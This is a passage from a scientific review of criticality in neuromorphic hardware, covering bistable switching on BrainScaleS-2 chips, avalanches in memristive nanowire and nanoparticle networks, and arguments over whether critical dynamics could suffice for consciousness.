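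The missing power law is the weakest part of this evidence. At 10 Hz per neuron, 512 neurons fire about 26 spikes per 5-millisecond bin, so empty bins are rare unless the network becomes almost silent. With so few empty bins between them, separate cascades would merge even in a network close to criticality. Bins equal to the average interval between spikes, as in the 32-neuron experiment, would have been only 0.2 milliseconds long. Because that is shorter than the 1-millisecond synaptic delay, they would have split single cascades.

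Simulations of 256 to 1,024 neurons provide stronger evidence that switching between two states produces the long correlations. At an input of 0.7 kHz, the larger networks kept the two preferred rates but spent less time at the rates between them. They therefore switched less often, and the autocorrelation time grew with network size, exceeding 1 second in the largest network.

### Why a small network can have two states

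Cramer and colleagues explain the switching with an equation for ρ, the fraction of neurons that are active:

dρ/dt = h − a·ρ − b·ρ² + √(ρ/N)·η

Here h is the external input and b limits activity at high levels. The coefficient a is positive when activity decays faster than the internal connections replace it, and negative when it decays more slowly. The last term is noise, which is weaker in larger networks and disappears when no neuron is active. Without noise or input, activity dies out when a is positive and sustains itself when a is negative, so a = 0 is the critical point of a continuous transition.

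The two states appear when a is sufficiently negative and the input satisfies

h < σ²/(2N)

where σ² is the strength of the noise. The network is then on the supercritical side and can sustain its own activity, but it is small enough for a chance fluctuation to extinguish that activity. It stays quiet until external spikes start it again. Plasticity and short-term depression play no part in the switching, which continues with fixed synapses. This distinguishes it from the bursts in Zierenberg and colleagues' model and from the switching in Millman and colleagues' model.

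The theory does not fully account for the simulations. Because the limit on h is inversely proportional to N, the quiet state should disappear if the network grows while its input stays the same. The simulations showed no sign of this in networks of up to 1,024 neurons. A 2022 conference abstract on the same work, *Autocorrelations in homeostatic spiking neural networks as a result of emergent bistable activity*, also reports that the bistability does not appear to vanish in larger networks, and suggests that the unequal weights stabilize it. The equation replaces those weights with averages, so it cannot be used to test this. Cramer and colleagues present the equation only as a qualitative explanation.

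The chip was nevertheless close to a phase transition. When Cramer and colleagues set all the weights by hand, stronger inhibition changed the network's firing from fast and regular to slow and irregular, and correlations lasted longest near the boundary between the two. The homeostatic rule brings the network close to this boundary because it makes excitatory and inhibitory weights nearly equal. A network can therefore organize itself towards a transition and have very long correlations there without showing critical fluctuations. The peer-reviewed version, Cramer, Kreft and colleagues (2023), has the same conclusion.

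### Rereading the smaller experiment

The 32-neuron network might also have been switching between two states. Neither its long autocorrelation time nor its branching ratio rules this out. The 2020 study's method would give m = 0.99 for the switching example above, even though that example contains no branching process, and m would also closely match the autocorrelation time.

The experiments differ in too many ways for the second simply to overturn the first:

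| | 32-neuron chip | 512-neuron chip |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity rule | Random growth, decay and weakening by spike timing | Correction towards a target rate |
| Synapses that adapt | External and internal | Internal only |
| Firing rate | About 20 Hz | About 10 Hz |
| Membrane time constant | 1.6 ms | 21.5 ms |
| Bin width for avalanches | Average interval between spikes | 5 ms |
| Avalanche sizes at low input | Power law with exponent near 1.5 | No power law |

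Switching is more plausible on the smaller chip because, all else being equal, the limit on h in the equation for ρ is 16 times higher with 32 neurons than with 512. Cramer and colleagues also noted in 2020 that the network tended to become unstable at the lowest values of K_ext, and attributed this to its small number of neurons.

The power law and the task results suggest that bistability is not the full explanation. Switching at a constant rate makes long active periods exponentially rare, so it would not normally produce a power law over two orders of magnitude. Knowing only whether a network is active or quiet also does little to help count the spikes of the last 25 milliseconds. The near-critical network was better at this task and retained information about its input for longer, so at least some of its correlations came from input still circulating. In 2022, Cramer and colleagues described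 bistability as complementing their earlier result.

Near-critical activity is still a reasonable interpretation of the small network, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seemed in 2020. Three of the supposedly separate signs (the long autocorrelation time, the high branching ratio and the agreement between them) describe the same decay of correlations. The obvious check is to see whether the network's firing rate had one preferred value or two. Researchers could also run the 2020 rule on the full-size chip with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons. This would repeat the finite-size test in hardware rather than software and show whether two states appear as the network grows.

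Input strength controlled how long the network retained information, and longer retention helped only with tasks that required it. It is still uncertain how much of that benefit is due to criticality, but the finding that different tasks need different amounts of memory does not depend on the answer.

### Self-tuning without criticality

*Stable recurrent dynamics in heterogeneous neuromorphic computing systems using excitatory and inhibitory plasticity* describes another analog system that tunes itself, though here the aim is stable, self-sustained activity. Its "cross-homeostatic" rule adjusts excitation and inhibition until the network reaches this state, despite differences between components. Without inhibition, the excitatory neurons would drive each other into runaway activity. Such networks can also store several stable memories at once.

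In branching terms, the excitatory neurons alone would be supercritical, and inhibition keeps the whole network stable. This does not show how close the whole network is to a critical point, and stable activity is not evidence of criticality. In 2015, Srinivasa and colleagues proposed criticality as a set-point partly so that engineers would not have to monitor and correct every component. Homeostatic rules on analog chips can already compensate for much of the variation between components by regulating firing rates, so the argument for a critical chip has to be that criticality improves its performance.

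## Experiments on memristive and nanowire networks

In memristive networks, connections form at random during fabrication, and the physics of the material changes each connection's strength as current flows. On BrainScaleS-2, by contrast, the connections between neurons follow a designed circuit, and researchers write the plasticity rule.

### Memristive junctions

A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has carried in the past. Caravelli, Milano and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems*, describe such a device with two equations:

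dx/dt = F(x, u)

y = H(x, u)·u

Here u is the input (such as a voltage), y is the output (such as a current), and x is the device's internal state. The second equation is Ohm's law with a conductance H that depends on x. Because the input changes x, the conductance depends on earlier inputs.

In a nanowire network, x describes how far a metal filament has grown. The wires are silver with a polymer coating one or two nanometres thick, which blocks most current where two wires cross. A voltage across the crossing pulls silver ions out of one wire and through the coating. The ions turn back into metal at the other wire and build up a filament. As the remaining gap narrows, electrons begin to tunnel across it and the conductance rises exponentially. A complete filament conducts about one conductance quantum, G₀, which corresponds to a resistance of 12,900 ohms. When the voltage drops, the filament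 dissolves within milliseconds to seconds. Using a connection therefore strengthens it temporarily, the opposite of short-term synaptic depression.

Films of tin particles consist of uncoated particles separated by gaps. An electric field pulls surface atoms into a small mound that narrows the gap, and a strong or lasting field extends the mound into a filament. The current through the filament can then break it. These changes take microseconds.

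### How the networks form

Researchers make a nanowire network by letting a drop of liquid containing the wires dry on an insulating surface. The wires land at random and form a junction wherever they cross. *Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks* (Hochstetter, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports a density equivalent to about 25,000 wires in a square half a millimetre wide.

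Researchers make a nanoparticle film by aiming a beam of metal particles at a surface that already has electrodes. Particles that touch form groups, with gaps between them. *Long-range temporal correlations in scale-free neuromorphic networks* identifies coverage, the fraction of the surface that the particles cover, as the quantity that controls the film's state. At the percolation threshold, the groups first join into a continuous path across the film. For overlapping discs placed at random, this happens at a coverage of about 68 per cent.

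Density matters much more for particles than for wires. Particles conduct wherever they touch, so a film well above the percolation threshold carries current through solid metal, and its gaps hardly matter. A few gaps control most of the current only near the threshold. The coating on nanowires insulates them from each other where they touch until a filament grows through it, so a nanowire network can switch even at twice its threshold density.

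### One avalanche, step by step

Hochstetter and colleagues simulated a small network of 100 wires and 261 junctions. The shortest route between its electrodes crossed nine junctions, and a filament grew only when the voltage across its junction exceeded 10 millivolts. With about 99 millivolts across the whole network, the following happened:

1. Junctions near the electrodes received the largest share of the voltage, and their filaments grew.
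2. After 0.8 seconds, one junction began to conduct. Its resistance fell, so the voltage across it dropped back to 10 millivolts.
3. The voltages along any route must add up to the applied voltage, so other junctions on the route took over the difference. This pushed some of them above 10 millivolts.
4. Those junctions switched too and passed voltage on to others.
5. After about 6 seconds, the last junction on the shortest route began to conduct. The nine junctions then shared the voltage equally, at 11 millivolts each, and all their filaments grew together. The network's conductance rose about a thousandfold.

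Below 90 millivolts, all nine junctions can settle at or below 10 millivolts, and the cascade stops before it crosses the network. So the network's threshold is the single-junction threshold multiplied by the number of junctions on the shortest route.

An avalanche of switching junctions differs from a spike avalanche in several ways. A junction that has switched stays conductive for some time instead of resetting as a neuron does after it fires. The avalanche consists of changes to the connections themselves, not signals travelling through them. Each switch also alters voltages throughout the circuit at once, whereas a spike reaches only the neuron's own targets. The device resembles the sandpile more than a neural network does in one respect, because the voltage that one junction loses passes to others on the same path. But this conserves voltage, not the number of switching events, so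 it does not ensure that each event triggers one more on average.

The drop in a junction's voltage limits its growth, much as a neuron's reset stops it from firing continuously. This doesn't protect the network from large avalanches, because the same drop makes other junctions more likely to switch. Filament breaking is the closest counterpart to synaptic depression. In a nanoparticle film, additional conducting routes increase the current, which breaks filaments, while too few routes leave larger voltages across the gaps, which builds new filaments. Neither kind of network has a counterpart to homeostatic plasticity with a target firing rate.

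### Avalanches in nanoparticle films

In 2019, Mallinson and co-workers reported the first evidence of critical avalanches in a self-assembled memristive network, using films of tin particles near the percolation threshold. In the conference summary *Avalanches, criticality and correlations in self-organised nanoscale networks*, Mallinson, Shirai and colleagues (2020) explain that they borrowed their analysis from neuroscience. They applied a voltage, recorded the conductance of the whole film and treated each sudden change as an event.

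According to Caravelli and colleagues, the sizes of the changes in conductance had a heavy-tailed distribution, and the intervals between events followed a power law. The correlations between events also decayed as a power law over several orders of magnitude in time. When Mallinson's group shuffled the order of the intervals as a control, the correlations decayed faster. The group found the same patterns when sampling the conductance a thousand times faster, so the results were not specific to one sampling rate.

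These controls show that the events are correlated in time, which is necessary for criticality but doesn't establish it. Caravelli and colleagues say that the avalanches also met stricter criteria. Hochstetter and colleagues agree, and describe the exponents as non-universal, meaning that they depend on details of the system. But all of this evidence comes from the film's total conductance, which doesn't show where an event occurred, so two unrelated cascades in different parts of the film would count as one if they overlapped in time.

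Carstens, Adejube and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like critical dynamics and long-range temporal correlations in percolating networks*, found that silver particles behaved similarly to tin particles, even when embedded in an insulating material. *Report on Neural-like Criticality in Ag-based Nanoparticle Networks* (2025) found avalanche criticality in each of several silver-based networks.

### Avalanches in nanowire networks

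Hochstetter and colleagues combined measurements with simulations. They could follow every junction in the simulations, but in the real networks they could detect events only in the total conductance, as in the nanoparticle experiments.

Close to the threshold voltage, both gave power laws for avalanche size and duration, and the exponents satisfied the scaling relation. The simulations also included a finite-size test, in which the power laws extended further in larger networks and their slopes stayed the same.

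In the simulations, avalanches stayed small at 70 per cent of the threshold voltage, and large ones were exponentially rare. At 105 and 180 per cent, the distribution had a bump of very large avalanches, which grew more prominent in larger networks. Voltage is therefore a control parameter that takes the network from subcritical through critical to supercritical activity.

However, this transition is discontinuous. In the simulated network, conductance jumped at 90 millivolts as the voltage rose, but an active network stayed conductive until the voltage fell below about 45 millivolts. Power laws normally occur at continuous transitions, and Hochstetter and colleagues call it surprising that they appear here. They suggest that disorder and the network's dependence on its past states produce the power laws, as in some magnetic materials. Reducing the difference between the junctions' on and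 off conductances should make the transition continuous, and they propose doing this by changing the thickness of the coating.

Under a constant voltage, the model network eventually stops switching, so the simulated avalanches also do not come from a lasting critical state. Their statistics describe how 1,000 different networks responded when the voltage came on. Real networks keep fluctuating because of noise and broken filaments, which the model leaves out.

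### Programming a critical state

Michieletti, Pilati and colleagues (2025), in *Self-organized Criticality in Neuromorphic Nanowire Networks With Tunable and Local Dynamics*, showed that criticality depends on the network's conductance as well as the voltage at any given moment. When they applied 0.1 volts, a network with an average conductance of 0.22 G₀ produced avalanches that passed all their tests of criticality, while one at 73 G₀ produced little except noise. They attribute this to the many thick, stable filaments in a highly conductive network. If one filament breaks, so many others share the change in voltage that none is likely to switch.

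The exponents from nanowires and nanoparticles resemble each other more than they resemble those of a branching process:

| Network | Size exponent | Duration exponent | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanowires, simulated (Hochstetter and colleagues) | 1.95 | 2.25 | 1.3 |
| Nanowires, measured (Hochstetter and colleagues) | 2.05 | 2.25 | 1.2 |
| Nanowires, measured (Michieletti and colleagues) | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.05 |
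| Nanoparticles, simulated | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Branching process (theory) | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

Every row satisfies the scaling relation, but the relation is a weak test when the growth exponent is close to 1. As with the avalanches in the rat recordings, it holds automatically if size is proportional to duration. In a branching process, an avalanche that lasts ten times as long has 100 times as many events. It has about 16 times as many in the measurements of Hochstetter and colleagues and about 11 times as many in those of Michieletti and colleagues, so long avalanches in the 2025 experiment were hardly more intense than short ones.

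Michieletti and colleagues then set another network to chosen conductances. For each one, they ramped up the voltage until the network reached it, then held the voltage at 1 volt. They measured the total conductance and the voltage between every pair of 14 additional electrodes, 91 pairs in all, and tested each pair's signal for criticality.

| Conductance | Whole network | Pairs of electrodes |
|---|---|---|
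| 0.40 G₀ | Not critical | Some critical |
| 0.81 G₀ | Close to critical | Most critical pairs |
| 1.81 G₀ | Not critical | Few critical pairs |

They conclude that parts of a network can be critical when the whole is not. This is possible, but the electrode pairs are not independent. In the middle state, most critical pairs involved electrode 6 or 7. If the voltage at one of these electrodes fluctuated strongly while the others stayed steady, every pair that included it would show nearly the same signal.

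The whole network's rating as "close to critical" in the middle state also needs caution. It failed the scaling relation and the shape collapse, and the rating rests partly on a branching ratio of 0.993. The network at 0.22 G₀ had a similar ratio of 0.998 but an autocorrelation time of 690 seconds, compared with 16 seconds in the middle state. The ratios are close only because the time bins differed. They imply bins of about 1.5 seconds at 0.22 G₀ and 0.12 seconds in the middle state, where 1.5-second bins would give a ratio of 0.91. Switching between a few stable conductance levels could also lengthen the correlations, as switching between two firing rates did on BrainScaleS-2.

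### Learning in these devices

Most demonstrations of learning use reservoir computing, as on BrainScaleS-2. Hochstetter and colleagues tested this in simulation by feeding the 100-wire network a triangular voltage wave and training a readout to turn the network's response into other waveforms. They moved the network between order and chaos by changing the amplitude and frequency of the input.

| Target wave | Best accuracy | Where performance was best |
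|---|---|---|
| Sine | At least 0.98 | Throughout the ordered range |
| Square | 0.86 | Ordered, close to the edge of chaos |
| Triangular, shifted by a quarter of a cycle | 0.69 | Ordered, close to the edge of chaos |
| Triangular, doubled frequency | 0.79 | Almost exactly at the edge of chaos |

Being near the transition between order and chaos improved performance on harder tasks but was unnecessary for the easiest. Avalanches there did not follow power laws, so the results are not evidence that critical avalanches improve computation. Hochstetter and colleagues attribute the absence of power laws to the rapidly changing input, which starts new avalanches before earlier ones have ended.

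Michieletti and colleagues ran a similar task on a real network in the middle state described above. With a sine wave as input, the readout reproduced all four target waves with more than 80 per cent accuracy, and one of them, a cosine wave, with 98 per cent. For the cosine and a sine wave of doubled frequency, the most useful signals tended to come from critical pairs of electrodes. For the other two targets, signal strength mattered more than criticality.

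A time delay explains the cosine result more simply than criticality does. A cosine is a sine shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and the signal at electrode 7 lagged behind the input by 0.19 seconds, almost a quarter of the input's one-second cycle. Any component that caused such a delay would help produce the cosine. Michieletti and colleagues also point out that they could assess criticality only under a steady voltage, not while the network performed the task.

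Memristive networks can also learn internally. Repeated stimulation strengthens particular routes, and a later input can activate them again. A strong current can break a wire, and a filament that grows across the break creates a new junction. This permanently alters the network's routes, so it can store information for longer than an ordinary filament. Caravelli and colleagues describe experiments with the n-back task, which requires comparing an item with one from n steps earlier. Positive and negative feedback on the network's answers turned short-term memories into long-term ones. The number of such memories a network can hold is unknown.

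### Density, voltage and self-organization

Researchers in this field use "self-organizing" more broadly than SOC theorists do. Caravelli and colleagues call a network self-organizing if it spontaneously acquires new structures or functions under electrical stimulation, which it can do without moving to a critical point.

The case for SOC is stronger in nanoparticle films. According to Hochstetter and colleagues, these films need a finely tuned density but not a finely tuned voltage, because broken filaments bring them to the critical state. *Self-Organized Memristive Ensembles of Nanoparticles Below the Percolation Threshold* gives a possible reason. The control parameter is the probability that current flows between neighbouring particles. Deposition sets its starting value, and the film's activity then changes it as filaments form. *Atomic scale dynamics drive brain-like avalanches* reports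 criticality only in a range of settings where the network tunes itself to an optimal number of conducting pathways. The film therefore seems to make the final adjustment itself, but only after the experimenter has brought it close to the threshold.

Nanowire networks have the opposite requirements, since their density can vary but someone has to choose the voltage. Hochstetter and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the voltage to find critical avalanches and that the role of self-organization needs further study. They suggest that noise and breaking filaments might keep a real network near its transition. If very large avalanches persisted alongside the power law, they would prefer to call the behavior self-organized bistability, in which a system brings itself to a discontinuous transition. Michieletti and colleagues call their result self-organized criticality, but they selected the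 critical state with a voltage ramp, and different networks needed different conductances.

Feedback could replace this manual choice. Caravelli and colleagues cite 2018 work by Scharnhorst and co-workers as evidence that feedback applied to a whole network can steer it towards different universality classes. Holding a network at its transition is a different goal, and a controller might do it by lowering the voltage after large avalanches and raising it during quiet periods, which would act like homeostatic plasticity. The network and controller together would then tune themselves, and a later section considers whether a system that needs such outside help still counts as self-organized.

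Nanoparticle films allow a more direct test of self-organization. Researchers could deposit a series of films with coverages slightly below and above the percolation threshold, apply the same voltage to all of them and track their avalanches over time. If the films self-organize, their avalanche statistics should converge from both sides of the threshold, and each film should return to the same state after a strong voltage pulse. The range of coverages over which the statistics converge would also measure how much of the tuning comes from the film's own dynamics.

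## Whether critical avalanches are enough for consciousness

Nobody appears to have claimed in print that a chip or a nanowire network is conscious because it produces critical avalanches. Several researchers link consciousness to criticality in brains, but the implications for machines depend on the kind of link they propose. Criticality could be a correlate that only changes along with consciousness, a necessary condition without which consciousness is impossible, a sufficient condition that guarantees consciousness, or the mechanism that produces it.

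### ConCrit and related proposals

Inbal Algom and Oren Shriki treat criticality as a mechanism in *The concrit framework*. They argue that near the critical point, a network's internal representations become richer and the network becomes more sensitive to its own state. A system capable of conscious experience is therefore more likely to be conscious near criticality, and to lose consciousness as it moves away. On this view, criticality is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for consciousness, and the framework leaves open which systems are capable of experience.

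In *From structure to experience*, Algom, Shriki and two colleagues distinguish a weak version of ConCrit from a strong one. In the weak version, being near criticality makes consciousness more likely or more intense. In the strong version, criticality is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They explain this as meaning that any significant change in conscious state must come with a measurable shift in distance from the critical point. That is weaker than the strong claim, because it allows some shifts to leave consciousness unchanged. They also limit the framework to biological systems whose consciousness researchers can assess independently, through behaviour and clinical criteria. They leave open whether a critical artificial system could have even minimal consciousness, because they think a system's material matters too.

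Following Spinoza, the same paper also makes the bolder claim that near-critical brain activity and conscious experience are identical, two aspects of one thing. If so, it is hard to see why the same activity in another material would not also be experience. Algom and colleagues say only that future work must clarify which biological and structural conditions experience requires.

Walter and Hinterberger (2022), in *Self-organized criticality as a framework for consciousness*, reviewed 71 publications from 1998 to 2021. They treat criticality as a correlate of consciousness that might serve as a measure of it, and as a framework that might unite existing theories, but they do not call it sufficient for consciousness. Only 16 of the publications reported human data, and the measures of criticality varied so much that Walter and Hinterberger found the results hard to generalize.

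The physicist Dante Chialvo says more explicitly, in *Life at the edge* (2018), that criticality is necessary for consciousness but that not every critical system is conscious. Other proposals mainly describe how conscious states change. *Consciousness Viewed in the Framework of Brain Phase Space Dynamics, Criticality* (2011) treats the loss of consciousness under anaesthesia as a phase transition. Yurchenko (2022), in *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates*, uses critical dynamics to describe the stream of consciousness as a chain of separate moments.

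Evidence from humans supports a correlation between criticality and consciousness. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* covers 49 studies, 33 of them on people alone, and most of them on anaesthesia, sleep or epilepsy. For every altered state, at least some studies found a departure from criticality, but most could not establish its direction. Tentatively, non-REM sleep looks subcritical and seizures supercritical, while psychedelics seem to bring the brain closer to criticality than normal waking does. *Large-scale signatures of unconsciousness are consistent with a departure from critical dynamics* (2015) also found a departure in brain scans of people under the anaesthetic propofol, which suggests that criticality could be necessary for conscious content. A study cited by Wilting and Priesemann provides evidence against a strict link.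 It found that focused attention makes brain activity subcritical, although people who are concentrating are plainly conscious. All these studies compare different states of brains that can be conscious, so they cannot show that criticality would make anything else conscious.

### The problem of cheap criticality

Critical avalanche statistics cannot be sufficient for consciousness. If they were, the sandpile model would be conscious, and so would a program of a few lines that simulates the critical branching process by tossing a virtual coin for each spike. A person could run the same program by hand with a real coin and a notepad, and hardly anyone would accept that this creates a mind.

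Chialvo's own examples make the problem worse. He and his colleagues found signs of critical fluctuations in the shapes of thousands of proteins, and a critical balance between splitting and merging in the networks of mitochondria that supply cells with energy. If criticality were enough for consciousness, a single cell would contain many conscious objects.

Physicists can use one theory of criticality for magnets, ant colonies and neurons because critical behavior depends so little on what a system is made of or what its parts do. Because of this universality, criticality alone cannot distinguish brains from other critical systems. Criticality can still help explain why one brain is conscious at some times and not at others, because most of the brain's other properties stay the same.

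The ConCrit mechanism does not avoid this problem. It relies on high entropy (a large variety of activity patterns), high susceptibility and scale-free activity, and the sandpile has at least the last two. Only the restriction to suitable biological systems excludes the sandpile.

One could instead accept the conclusion. On the Spinozist view in *From structure to experience*, every body has some mental aspect, even a stone, although a stone is too simple for reflective awareness. A sandpile would then have a mental aspect, but so would a heap of sand that never produced an avalanche, and criticality could affect only how rich that aspect was.

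### Power laws from units that do not interact

Avalanche statistics are even easier to produce than criticality. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, Touboul and Destexhe replaced the units of a simulated network with random units that did not interact, and the power laws remained.

A slowly drifting firing rate that all the units share can produce this result, as in the calculation by Priesemann and Shriki. Suppose that at least one neuron fires in a given time bin with probability p. If p never changes, the probability that an avalanche lasts exactly T bins is

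(1 − p)·p^(T−1)

and long avalanches are exponentially rare. Now suppose that the shared rate drifts slowly, so that p differs from one avalanche to the next and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Averaging over p gives

P(T) = 1/T − 1/(T + 1) = 1 / [T·(T + 1)]

For long avalanches this is close to T^(−2), the duration distribution of a critical branching process. But no spike triggers any other, so m is zero. The long avalanches come from periods when the shared rate is high.

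This simple case would fail at least one test for a branching process. The number of spikes per bin grows only slowly with duration, so the size exponent is near 2 instead of 3/2. But this slow growth also makes average size almost proportional to duration, so the scaling relation still roughly holds.

Interacting networks can also produce power laws without being critical. Walter and Hinterberger cite a noncritical model by Friedman and Landsberg in which a hierarchy of modules produced power laws for both avalanche size and duration.

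Unconnected neurons can produce the avalanche statistics of a critical network if their shared firing rate drifts in the right way. If those statistics were enough for consciousness, these neurons would be conscious. Anyone who links consciousness to criticality therefore has to mean criticality itself rather than just its statistics.

### Criticality as a necessary condition only

Chialvo argues that criticality is necessary for consciousness but not enough. He bases this on Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), which equates consciousness with integrated information (Φ), the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. A high Φ requires parts that differ from one another but still work together. Chialvo compares this to phases of matter. In a disordered phase the parts act independently, and in an ordered phase they all do the same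 thing. They combine variety with coordination only near the critical point. A brain could move between these phases without changing its wiring.

Several simulations support a link between criticality and integrated information, measured as Φ. According to Walter and Hinterberger, Kim and Lee modelled oscillating brain regions on a map of human brain connections. Their estimate of Φ was highest at the coupling strength where the network was also most susceptible, and they concluded that criticality is necessary for integrating information in the human brain. However, a peak in Φ is not enough to show that criticality is necessary. Popiel and colleagues simulated 159 random five-node networks and found that subcritical networks could also have high Φ, although the highest values occurred near the critical point. Since networks this small can show such a peak, it also doesn't imply that a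 network integrates a large amount of information.

If criticality is treated as a necessary condition for consciousness, the condition also needs a tolerance around a branching ratio of 1. The median ratio in Wilting and Priesemann's animal recordings was 0.98, so requiring exactly 1 would exclude those animals. Any tolerance that includes them also includes the coin-tossing program, the growth model of Kalle Kossio and colleagues at m = 0.995, and probably the 32-neuron network on BrainScaleS-2. The nanoparticle films would pass if their avalanches reflect true criticality. The 512-neuron network probably would not, because its long correlations came from switching between two firing rates. Passing would be little evidence that any of these systems is conscious, because a necessary condition can only rule systems out.

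### Integration, a workspace or a body

Perhaps criticality matters for consciousness only in a system that already has some other feature. The best-developed candidates for that feature come from existing theories of consciousness, but no one seems to have published work applying them to the networks in earlier sections.

IIT requires integration, and *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) explains that, under this theory, only systems with feedback loops can integrate information. The deep networks of Vock and Meisel pass signals in one direction only, so they would not meet this requirement however close they came to the edge of chaos. Unconnected neurons would also fail, because the whole adds nothing to the parts. Recurrent networks on chips, memristive networks and cultures all have feedback, so they could have some integrated information (Φ), but feedback alone would not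 show that they have much. *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (2024) proposes a hypothetical process for training spiking networks on neuromorphic hardware to reach high Φ, but reports no result from a working chip.

In global workspace theory, by contrast, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once, such as memory and attention. This happens through ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining burst of activity across distant brain regions. Criticality seems compatible with ignition because a small input can set off a very large response near a critical point.

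In *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology are consistent with large-scale brain communication at criticality*, Tagliazucchi (2017) simulated 998 connected brain regions. When he activated two regions in turn, the second signal was more likely to spread if the delay was longer. This resembles masking, in which one image prevents people from noticing another shown at nearly the same time. When two stimuli competed, they did not both spread through the network. Estimated Φ, the measure of consciousness in integrated information theory, was also highest at the critical point. Tagliazucchi concluded that criticality could reconcile this theory with global workspace theory.

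The simulation reproduces the spread of a signal, but its regions only pass activity on. A workspace also needs processes that use what they receive. The critical networks in earlier sections lack these too, since a large avalanche reaches many units but delivers no content to separate systems for memory, attention or report.

Other researchers emphasize the body. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* lists eight features that most consciousness researchers would supposedly accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness. They include a workspace, an evaluative system, agency and embodiment, and a distinction between self and other, but not criticality. The cultures that played Pong controlled a paddle and received feedback, which is at most a very simple form of agency. The experiments did not show that the cultures distinguished themselves from their surroundings.

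The table compares some of these systems. Its entries are inferences from how each system works, not published assessments.

| System | Near a critical point | Feedback loops | Workspace | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandpile | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unconnected neurons with a shared rate | No, despite power laws | No | No | No |
| Deep networks of Vock and Meisel | Yes, between order and chaos | No | No | No |
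| 32-neuron network on BrainScaleS-2 | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Nanoparticle films | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Cultures playing Pong | Closer than at rest | Yes | No | Simulated paddle only |
| Freely moving rats | Yes, by some measures | Yes | Plausibly | Yes |

Only the rats plausibly meet all four requirements, and people already had good reasons to think rats are conscious before anyone measured their avalanches.

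In *Matter & Mind Matter*, Birkoben and Kohlstedt (2022) recommend criticality, growth and homeostasis as guidelines for building neuromorphic hardware, but warn that these may not be enough for mental functions. They add temporal binding, the hypothesis that neurons in different brain areas fire in synchrony when they represent features of the same object, such as its colour and shape. A network at the onset of synchrony, like Khoshkhou and Montakhab's, is partly synchronized, but that alone does not meet this requirement because its synchrony does not represent anything.

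*A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) describes atomic switch networks (self-organizing networks of memristive junctions) as interesting candidates for testing ideas about artificial consciousness. It cites their memory, their scale-free wiring and their ability to predict time series using little energy. These properties are reasons to study the networks, but a device could have all three without being conscious.

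A supporter of criticality could also require the network to reach the critical point by itself. The sandpile would pass that test too.

### Responses to perturbation

Another reply is that avalanches are the wrong measurement, and that researchers should instead test how a system responds to a disturbance. Casali and colleagues introduced one such test in 2013, the perturbational complexity index. A magnetic pulse excites part of the cortex, electrodes record the response, and the index estimates how many distinct patterns are needed to describe it. A response that stays in one place or looks the same everywhere gives a low value. Responses are complex and long-lasting in awake people but fade quickly in unconscious states. Tagliazucchi suggests that the complex responses could indicate criticality, since susceptibility to disturbance is highest at the critical point.

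This is a stricter test than a power law. Unconnected neurons would fail it, because a pulse to one has no effect on the others, but a simulated network with fixed random connections might do quite well. At m = 0.98, one added spike leads to 50 spikes on average, including the first, and the neurons that fire depend on where the spike was added. The index may therefore be almost as easy to satisfy as criticality. The evidence linking it to consciousness also comes from human brains, so a high value on a chip would not mean the same thing.

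No one appears to have calculated the index for the neuromorphic networks described in earlier sections. Cramer and colleagues came closest when they gave the 32-neuron network six extra input spikes, but they did not measure the complexity of the response. The test would be easy to run on BrainScaleS-2.

### One network on a chip and in software

Researchers often run the same kind of network on an analog chip and in software. Cramer and colleagues did so with their 512-neuron network, and *Robustness from structure* (2017) describes experiments with other spiking networks in software and on an analog chip called Spikey. Suppose two such versions had matching avalanche sizes, branching ratios and responses to added spikes. These measures are all calculated from spike times, so they wouldn't distinguish the chip from the software. If a purely dynamical criterion were correct, either both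 versions would be conscious or neither would.

IIT allows a different answer, because Φ depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an example from Tononi and Christof Koch, in which a small system has some integrated information while a larger feedforward system with the same function has none. They compare this pair to a brain and its digital simulation. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the computer would probably divide into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran, but a silicon brain whose causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's would be conscious.

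BrainScaleS-2 falls between these cases. Its analog neurons make it more like a silicon brain than a simulation is, but processors update its digital synaptic weights. Applying IIT would require analysing all these physical parts, not just the network diagram. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, who support IIT, discuss machines more generally in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), but nobody seems to have published an analysis of this chip. Under IIT, the chip might also break down into small parts. Barrett and Mediano, however, argue that Φ, the measure IIT uses, is not well defined for physical systems in general.

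A common argument against conscious software is that simulated rain makes nothing wet. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* argues that rain can be observed from outside, whereas consciousness is accessible only from the first-person perspective and may depend on a system's internal organization. The comparison also fits criticality poorly, because a program that simulates a critical cascade does generate a cascade of numbers with critical statistics, even though the currents in the processor need not be critical. A defender of ConCrit could therefore require the physical activity itself to be critical, which would distinguish the analog chip from the software. Nobody seems to have argued this in print, and it would not solve the problem that very simple systems can be critical, since a piece of iron at its critical temperature would still meet the requirement.

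*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreements to the level of description that each theory treats as decisive: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. The chip and the software could match in behaviour and computation but differ in causal structure, so further measurements of their spikes would not settle the dispute.

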